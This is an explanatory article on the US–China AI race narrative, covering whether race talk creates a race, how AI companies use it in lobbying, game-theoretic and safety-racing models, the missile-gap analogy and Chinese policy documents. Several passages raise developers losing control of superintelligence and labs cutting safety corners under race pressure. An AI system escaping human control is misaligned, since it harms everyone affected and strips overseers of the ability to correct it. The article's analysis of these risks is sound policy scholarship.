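# The US–China AI race argument: whether talk of a race creates one, and how AI companies use it in lobbying

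## The two charges and what "race" means

The US–China AI race argument is a dispute over the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced artificial intelligence first, and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. This claim has become a standard premise of American policy. The law professors Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Both parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

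*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer) traces the American fear of losing back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them, to limit China's supply of compute, the chips and processing power needed to train and run AI. The Trump administration published its Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. By December 2026 Chinese models were about three months behind American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, took to match the earlier scores of frontier models, the most capable of their time. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company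 Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Two separate charges

Critics make two charges against the race narrative. The first is that it helps create the race it describes, because Americans who believe China is racing act on that belief, and the Chinese see this and decide they had better race too. The second is that it serves the companies that repeat it, which want light regulation, public money and preemption (federal law or action that overrides state law).

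A story that the sociologist Robert Merton told in 1948, with one addition, shows why the charges are independent. In his story, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so bring the bank down. They are sincere and gain nothing. If we add a shop across the street that sells safes, the shopkeeper who passes the rumor on does gain, and would gain just as much if the bank really were insolvent. One would look at the bank's books to find out whether the rumor caused the collapse, and at the shop's to find out whether it sold safes.

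Merton called what the depositors did a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which "a false definition of the situation" leads people to behave in a new way that makes the false idea come true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into three steps: X believes that Y is p, X therefore does b, and because of b, Y becomes p. The first charge is that the United States believes China is racing, responds with a round of chip controls or a crash program, and so causes China to race.

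Biggs adds two conditions. The first is that the people involved misread what happened, taking Y's eventual conduct as proof that they were right all along. The second is that Y would have turned out differently had X believed something else. Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the start, because sometimes Y had no settled character to be right or wrong about. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is better to ask whether the crowd would have gone home had the police held off than whether it was already violent. The same approach may be useful with China, whose leaders may have had no fixed intention about advanced AI when Americans began to describe one.

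The first charge depends on what China would have done without American talk of a race. If China would have raced anyway, the American belief was an accurate forecast, though talk of a race might still have sped up a contest already under way. The evidence for the second charge is what companies asked for in Washington and the state capitals and what they got, so that charge can be judged without facts about Beijing.

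Critics often combine the two charges. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length from the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk. He calls the race narrative a fiction in significant respects and observes that many of its promoters stand to benefit from it. Both points may be true, but the benefit is only a reason to check the promoters' claims more carefully, since a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one.

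### Four contests under one name

The phrase "AI race" has long been vague. In 2020 the House Armed Services Committee urged the country to focus on winning "the AI race". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites this as a case where nobody could tell whether winning meant world domination or an edge in ordinary economic competition. People use the phrase for at least four different contests.

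The most dramatic race is the one to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some writers set a higher bar, the level of the most competent people. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might follow soon afterwards, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Coming first would matter enormously if it brought a "decisive strategic advantage", by which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book, meant a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI.

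Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions underneath this view:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who that is.
4. Somebody else is already racing, or is likely to.

Without the fourth, there is no urgency. Without the second, they argue, the contest is hardly a race, because a race needs a finish. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but there is no finish at which one of them wins.

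That second assumption has drawn a lot of criticism. The writer Dan Wang doubts it because Chinese labs are close enough to follow an American breakthrough quickly, and because the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the bomb's history supports both sides, because getting it first mattered a great deal during the Second World War, but coming second or third may have mattered much less in the Cold War. Whether "race" is the right word then depends on how powerful a weapon AI turns out to be and which of those two periods the present resembles.

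Military AI is a different contest that does not require AGI. Armed forces want software that sifts intelligence, speeds up decisions and steers drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called this a race in which "speed wins", and has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. Arbel and Tokson object that this contest has no end point. They argue that each side keeps copying the other's new capabilities, so a lead becomes permanent only if its holder uses it to conquer or cripple the rival. If that is the plan, they say, officials should put it to the public.

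The race can also mean a contest for world market share. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, gave this contest an unusually clear test: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The stack includes chips, data centers, models and standards. China's habit of giving models away makes sense in this contest, because once a company releases a model's weights, other organizations can run the model on their own machines, and it can spread well beyond what its maker could serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko 2026) describes how Moonshot ran out of computing capacity three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers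 share them. It is less clear that anyone could hold such a lead for long. Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that lock customers in, and customers can switch models when a cheaper one appears.

The last contest is among American companies. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that a race to AGI exists and that the companies in it are American. Consistent with that view, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, by Brookings' count. These companies would have reason to fear one another even if China stopped competing.

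Evidence about one of these contests is poor evidence about the rest. The 93-day figure shows that Chinese engineers can build models nearly as good as the best publicly released American ones, but not that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence, since a government that only wanted cheap AI in its factories would also want good models. Similarly, download counts are evidence about market share but almost no evidence about military power.

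Even the size of the gap depends on what is being measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions developers could not see. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, judged China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The gap also changes from month to month. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, only one American model beat it on a widely used index, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). New American models pulled ahead again in November.

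The different meanings also lead to opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China. Selling them gives away the lead in a race to AGI, but in a race for market share, refusing to sell them sends customers to Chinese chipmakers. Sacks has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) similarly contrasts a country preparing for war, which keeps its best systems to itself, with one seeking economic supremacy, which wants to sell them.

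The same company may use both senses. Altman has said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was talking about infrastructure when he told an audience that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", a remark quoted in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. Anyone who switches between the two senses can use the urgency of the first to argue for a measure that affects only the second.

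### The camps

Cooperation advocates hold that the United States and China should limit AI risks together, and that race talk makes this harder. Among them, Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign yet that China is bent on superintelligence, but worry that it may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. They want the two countries to work jointly on safety research. The camp also includes the contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School. They think the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to bring a race about, as Computer Weekly reported in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Cooperation advocates still acknowledge the rivalry, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now.

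China hawks believe the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about regulation. Some want safety rules as well. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, favor strict export controls and closer ties between AI companies and the Pentagon. They also want the government to evaluate frontier models for misuse and pursue narrow cooperation with Beijing, as Washington once did with Moscow on nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that a healthy lead is itself a safety measure, because the leader can give up part of it to slow down when AI development becomes dangerous.

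Other hawks want deregulation. Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", without "European style regulations". Sacks defended President Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without regard to whether China would do the same. Several officials on this side reject the idea that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction". The two kinds of hawk also differ in focus, with many of the first thinking about AGI and many of the second about market share.

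The remaining camp, critics of corporate power, is not mainly concerned with catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, treats AGI in *The AGI Mythology* as "the argument to end all arguments", a promise so large that ordinary objections seem petty. It also writes of "so-called" existential risks. This camp cares most about the second charge, which would stand even if American talk had no effect on China. These critics are therefore useful allies for cooperation advocates in a fight over a state AI law, though the alliance becomes awkward when they discuss superintelligence.

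## How talk of a race can produce one

The argument that talk of a race can produce one predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers, and worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would rise. They thought the talk had some basis, since research groups were already competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. That argument did not depend on American talk changing what China wanted.

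Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI executives were addressing Washington, she wrote, but China was "an audience too". If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they could try to catch up or to stop AI development altogether, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Werner believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, and she grants that raising the alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed while Washington moved slowly. She did not think that was the situation in August 2024, when she estimated that China was about a year behind.

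By 2026, Arbel and Tokson were calling the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", roughly a self-fulfilling prophecy. They connect it to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. They argue that the metaphor "manufactures" such a dilemma as well as describing it.

Two governments that never mentioned a race could still fall into one through a security dilemma, if neither could tell what the other's data centers were for. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. The same chips can train a customer-service model or a targeting system. Talk of a race might make the dilemma worse by leading each government to assume the most alarming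 purpose for the other's data centers.

This mechanism explains how talk of a race could produce one, but it is mostly conditional. Rendall and colleagues warn that the narrative may push China to race, citing Werner, whose argument rests on what Chinese leaders would do if they accepted the premise. Each step in the mechanism is therefore worth examining separately.

### The chain, link by link

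The first step in the argument is that American statements change what Chinese leaders believe. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and has written of an "eternal 1991", which Chinese Communist Party officials would recognize as a reference to the Soviet Union's collapse that year. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that language of this kind gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry about their security.

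This link breaks if Chinese leaders treat the speeches as salesmanship, or as the sort of thing American politicians say about China anyway. It also breaks if they had reached the same view from other evidence. They would have learned from the chip controls of October 2022 that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI, even if no American had ever used the word "race". A critic can reasonably reply that race talk helped bring about the controls, but that changes the charge to one that the talk influenced American policy and China responded to the policy.

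Next, Chinese leaders have to act on the belief by spending more and sharing less. Werner's examples are China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. But by her own account, the fund was the third such round in a decade, so China was subsidizing chips well before American AI executives began to talk as she describes.

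A government could also accept the claims about AI's importance and still not race. It might lack the chips, or it might decide that AI's importance is a reason to negotiate. It might also prefer to follow closely behind, which has so far meant only a short delay. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

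In the third link, Americans take what China does as proof that they were right. For example, in October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Enterprise Institute's reply, which pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, and his roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu's plan is evidence of Alibaba's ambitions, but it is evidence of Beijing's only to the extent that the Chinese state directs or shares them, which the example doesn't establish.

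Chinese spending, like the quality of Chinese models, is ambiguous evidence of a race. A country might set up a large chip fund because it is racing to AGI, because it wants AI in its factories, or because the United States has just cut its chip supply. Talk of a race won't lead American officials to misread the spending if they keep all three explanations in mind, or if they can independently check what China is building.

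Finally, the American response has to set off another round. Arbel and Tokson say the process sustains itself because each round of investment is new evidence that the competition is real. It might, but the responses can also shrink with each round. If each side responds to the other's last step with one half as large, a first step of 1 leads to responses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. The total grows without limit only if the responses stay about as large as the steps they answer, and budgets, power shortages and voters may all keep them smaller.

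If each of these four links were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the whole chain would be about 41 percent likely. That is high enough to worry about, but much lower than one would guess from how natural the story sounds.

### The missile gap

The usual precedent is the missile gap of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 forecast that the Soviets would have their first ten during 1959, and that they could have 100 about a year later and 500 a year or two after that. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

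The missile gap was in the United States' favor. By September 1961, American intelligence had used spy satellite photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians usually say the Soviets had four operational missiles at the time, while the United States had a few dozen.

What happened next fits the first charge quite well. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. In March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the missile programs anyway, and by 1967 the American force had grown to 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Soviet leaders, who now really were far behind, tried to make up some of the difference in 1962 by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. After that failed, they built intercontinental ones until they passed the American total around 1970. The buildup that Americans had feared in 1958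 arrived about a decade late, and it was partly a response to the missiles they had built because of that fear. The Soviet Union would surely have deployed some intercontinental missiles in any case, since it was developing them before anyone in Washington spoke of a gap.

The Air Force stood to get the new missiles, and its intelligence branch held to the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry's lobbying resembles past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

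But the analogy fails in some important ways. The missile gap was a mistake about numbers that photographs could correct. AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, "escapes easy counting". The present argument is also largely about what the Chinese government is trying to do, which satellite images can't show.

Moreover, Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in his missiles, while Beijing has not advertised any ambition it may have to win a race to superintelligence in anything like that way. A missile in its silo also poses little danger to the country that owns it, so the extra American missiles of the 1960s were at worst expensive and provocative. Advanced AI might be dangerous to whoever builds it, which changes the incentives.

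### Three games

Whether talk can start a race depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, and let q be the probability one government assigns to the other choosing restraint. The table gives illustrative payoffs for three situations.

| Outcome for one side | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |
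|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint is the better choice | if q is above 2/3 | never | always |

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and racing if it does not. Suppose restraint is worth 4 to a government if the other side also restrains and 0 if the other side races, while racing is worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases. If q is the probability that the other side restrains, the expected value of restraint is 4q and that of racing is 2 + q, so restraint is better only when q exceeds 2/3. A government that puts q at 0.8 expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If talk of a race lowers its estimate to 0.5, the figures become 2 and 2.5, and it races, though only its belief about the other side has changed.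 If the other government reasons the same way, both race and end up with 2 each instead of 4, just as the depositors in Merton's bank run cause the failure they fear.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The expected payoff from racing is now 2 + 3q, which is higher than the 4q from restraint at every possible value of q. Race talk can lower q, but it doesn't change either side's choice, because each would race even if it completely trusted the other not to. Many hawks think the real contest is like this.

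In the last game, the payoff for racing alone is 3 again, but the payoff when both race is −1, on the assumption that two governments in a hurry may lose control of what they build. The expected payoff from racing is then 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1, which is always 1 less than the payoff from restraint. Even a government certain that its rival was racing would do better to hold back. Race talk is harmless here too, provided that both governments see the danger.

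The first charge, that talk of a race creates one, therefore holds only if the two sides are in an assurance game and the talk lowers trust from above the threshold to below it. Both sides still hold back if talk lowers q from 0.95 to 0.75. If q was only 0.3 before the talk began, the two sides were already not holding back, so the talk did not cause the race.

The claim that China is racing lowers q, while the claim that the winner gains a lasting advantage changes the payoffs, which helps the critics' case. Persuading a government that the loser will live in subjection might lower its payoff for restraining alone from 0 to −4. It would then have to be more than 6/7 (about 86 percent) sure of the other side's restraint, so its original confidence of 80 percent would no longer be enough. Persuading it that the winner takes everything might raise its payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5, which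 would turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Talk may therefore have put the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, although a hawk could correctly say that talk makes no difference once they are in one.

### Which game is it?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and try to show this from the hawks' own premises. Hawks assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, Katzke and Futerman reason, China would have strong grounds to sabotage, steal from or even attack an American project before it was finished. They see only three ways the United States could escape this danger. China might fail to notice how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which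 is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might think it could win, which implies a race so close that neither country has a lead it could use to work on safety.

An advantage big enough to overwhelm a nuclear power would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would conflict with the goal of defending democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone.

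They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each side if both restrain, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to the racer and 0 to the other side if only one races. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent confidence that the other side will restrain. They conclude that methods for verifying an agreement could be far from perfect. The same result weakens the first charge, that talk of a race can create one, though they do not discuss this. If 11 percent is enough, talk that cuts trust from 80 percent to 50, or even to 20, will not start a race. The worse a race would be for everyone, the harder it is for talk to cause one, as long as leaders understand how bad it would be.

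The threshold may be much higher, though, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. In this example, a few alarming speeches could matter a great deal. The paper's case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how likely war, loss of control and a domestic seizure of power are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of loss of control.

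Abraham and colleagues at the research organization RAND derive the condition that determines which game the countries are playing, rather than assuming one. In their model, each country chooses either a careful pace of development or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c from accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, where mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable.

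Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 2. With a shared cost of 1, both countries accelerate. With a shared cost of 3, each will be careful if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other will be too, because the threshold is the gain divided by the cost. With a shared cost of 20, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

No shared cost, however large, produces the harmony game in this model, because one country's acceleration imposes the whole cost on both. A country whose rival is already accelerating gains no safety by holding back, so it may as well try to win. In the harmony game in the table, one side's restraint still averts the worst outcome. Which game applies depends on whether American restraint makes the world any safer while China races or only changes who causes the accident, a question that arguments about trust tend to overlook.

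In Roussel and colleagues' model, one country's caution makes the world somewhat safer even if its rival races, because the careful country might still win, and its system would then be safe. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a state that races wins, and define C as the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By their formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 on a scale where 1 means winner takes all, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. So governments that put C at 1.2 cannot avoid a race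 if they believe the winner takes all, but trust could prevent one if they believe the advantage is only 0.7. If one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other races to overtake it.

The downside that governments perceive is what matters here, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it has been growing. But their evidence is mostly Western: American polls, open letters, a British summit and the Biden executive order that Trump revoked. Evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks would be more useful.

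*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with simpler assumptions. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make the contest an assurance game, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. How bad it would be to lose to the other side doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs before it will pause, as the fall from 0 to −4 did in the earlier example.

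Other modelers are more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes things worse, and only accumulating shared risks, such as misalignment, might create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about repeated rounds, finding that the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries careful if careful development benefits them more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

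These writers disagree about the value of coming first, the size of the shared risk and the effect of one side's restraint, not about the mathematics. Those three quantities determine which game the two countries are playing, and therefore whether talk can start a race. Nobody knows what they are, and the people with the strongest views about them also have the strongest views about China.

### What racing does to safety

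*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why teams building a dangerous machine might skimp on safety even though they would have to live with the result. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

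When a team does not know how capable any team is, including itself, cutting its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity e. But if the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams, the cut makes its own AI riskier by the same amount. The gain and the loss balance when s equals μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, s is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

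Race talk corresponds to enmity (e) in this model. People who say a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe are saying that e is 1. Hegseth prefers speed to perfect alignment, as one would expect from a team with a high e.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can be more dangerous when they know how capable their rivals are. With that knowledge, the leading team's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity (e), so a team that knows it is barely ahead takes very few precautions. For two teams with full enmity and a μ of 1, open knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3. Regular announcements that China is only a few months behind might therefore do some harm even when accurate.

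In a later model, presented in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile laggard close behind the leader cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the leader is most reckless when the two are level.

The model also leaves out some reasons for caution. It assumes that every gain in safety slows a team down by an equal amount, which is not true of all safety work, since customers and generals both want systems that follow instructions. And when enmity is at its maximum, it treats a disaster as no worse for a team than losing the race. If a disaster would kill everyone, including the winners, a team has more reason to be careful than the model assumes. On the other hand, the teams don't have to be countries, so two companies in San Francisco that feared each other enough would behave the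 same way.

Rendall and colleagues also describe harms that are not in the equations. A race would leave less time to work on alignment and would draw money and researchers away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Arbel and Tokson raise the possibility that the race gives labs "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A lab could use that alibi even if it did not believe in the race and China was not racing.

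## Whether China was racing, and whether American words changed that

Talk of a race to AGI is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if China was not racing when Americans began to say it was, and started later because they said so. There is fairly good public evidence that Beijing was not racing, but much less evidence that American words changed its course, partly because other events in the same years would have changed Chinese policy anyway.

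### The commission's missing evidence

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI as the top priority in its annual report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in sections recommending that the United States race to build it. Reuters had printed Helberg's remark unchallenged in a 300-word story, which Lovely expected far more people to read than the report.

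Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. It defined AGI both as a system at least as good as people in every domain and as one that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it was unclear what the program was supposed to build. These mistakes make it less likely that the commission had good technical evidence, though they are not evidence of what China wanted.

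Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to AGI, and the commissioners may have heard evidence in classified briefings. Still, people who ask Congress for a wartime effort have a strong reason to publish their best evidence, or at least to say that it exists. The essayist Gwern, replying to Lovely, relayed a report by Steve Hsu. Hsu was a long-time China hawk, but he had found no interest in an AI arms race at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing.

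As evidence of Beijing's aims, Lovely cited the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, or about $190 billion in today's money. He compared this with a commercial forecast for the same year, which put the Chinese market at $155 billion, the American one at $224 billion and the world's at $827 billion. The target was therefore about a fifth above the forecast for China, but still below the one for the United States. That is an ordinary ambition for an industrial policy, but a very small one for a government that expects machines to replace most human thinking. However, the State Council wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, both for Lovely's argument and for hawks who quote the 2030 goal as proof of a race.

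### Who tells the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case against the narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues in an extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the Chinese mostly don't describe AI development that way. He shares some of the hawks' view, finding it plausible that AI will at some point speed up AI research so much that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is already competing for that advantage.

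The origin of a story does not settle whether it is true. A government that was racing in secret would not promote the story either, just as Washington kept quiet about the Manhattan Project until it had used the bomb. So the argument needs evidence about China itself, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke offer some in The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. They add that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

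### What Beijing has put in writing

A month after the White House published "Winning the Race", the Chinese government issued its own main AI policy, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its targets concern use, with the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents supposed to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials are to promote AI in crop breeding, elder care, housekeeping and public tenders, and to treat it abroad as "an international public good". According to Transformer, the policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Economies took decades to absorb each of those, and no country gained a monopoly by having one first.

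The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, does mention AGI. In the English version, Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

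In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese term in the clause translates more literally as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. The government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, so Beijing apparently considers it something to explore by 2030 but not a task for this year. Costigan thinks the clause is the closest the plan comes to AGI, though a list of brain science projects also includes a commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". That project appears beside work on brain monitoring and looks like neuroscience, not an attempt to scale up language models.

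The passage that should interest hawks most describes the government's plan to conduct feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". The government would need these clusters to reach AGI by the American method of training ever larger models, but it would also need them to serve ordinary AI to a billion people. Governments usually order feasibility studies before deciding whether to build.

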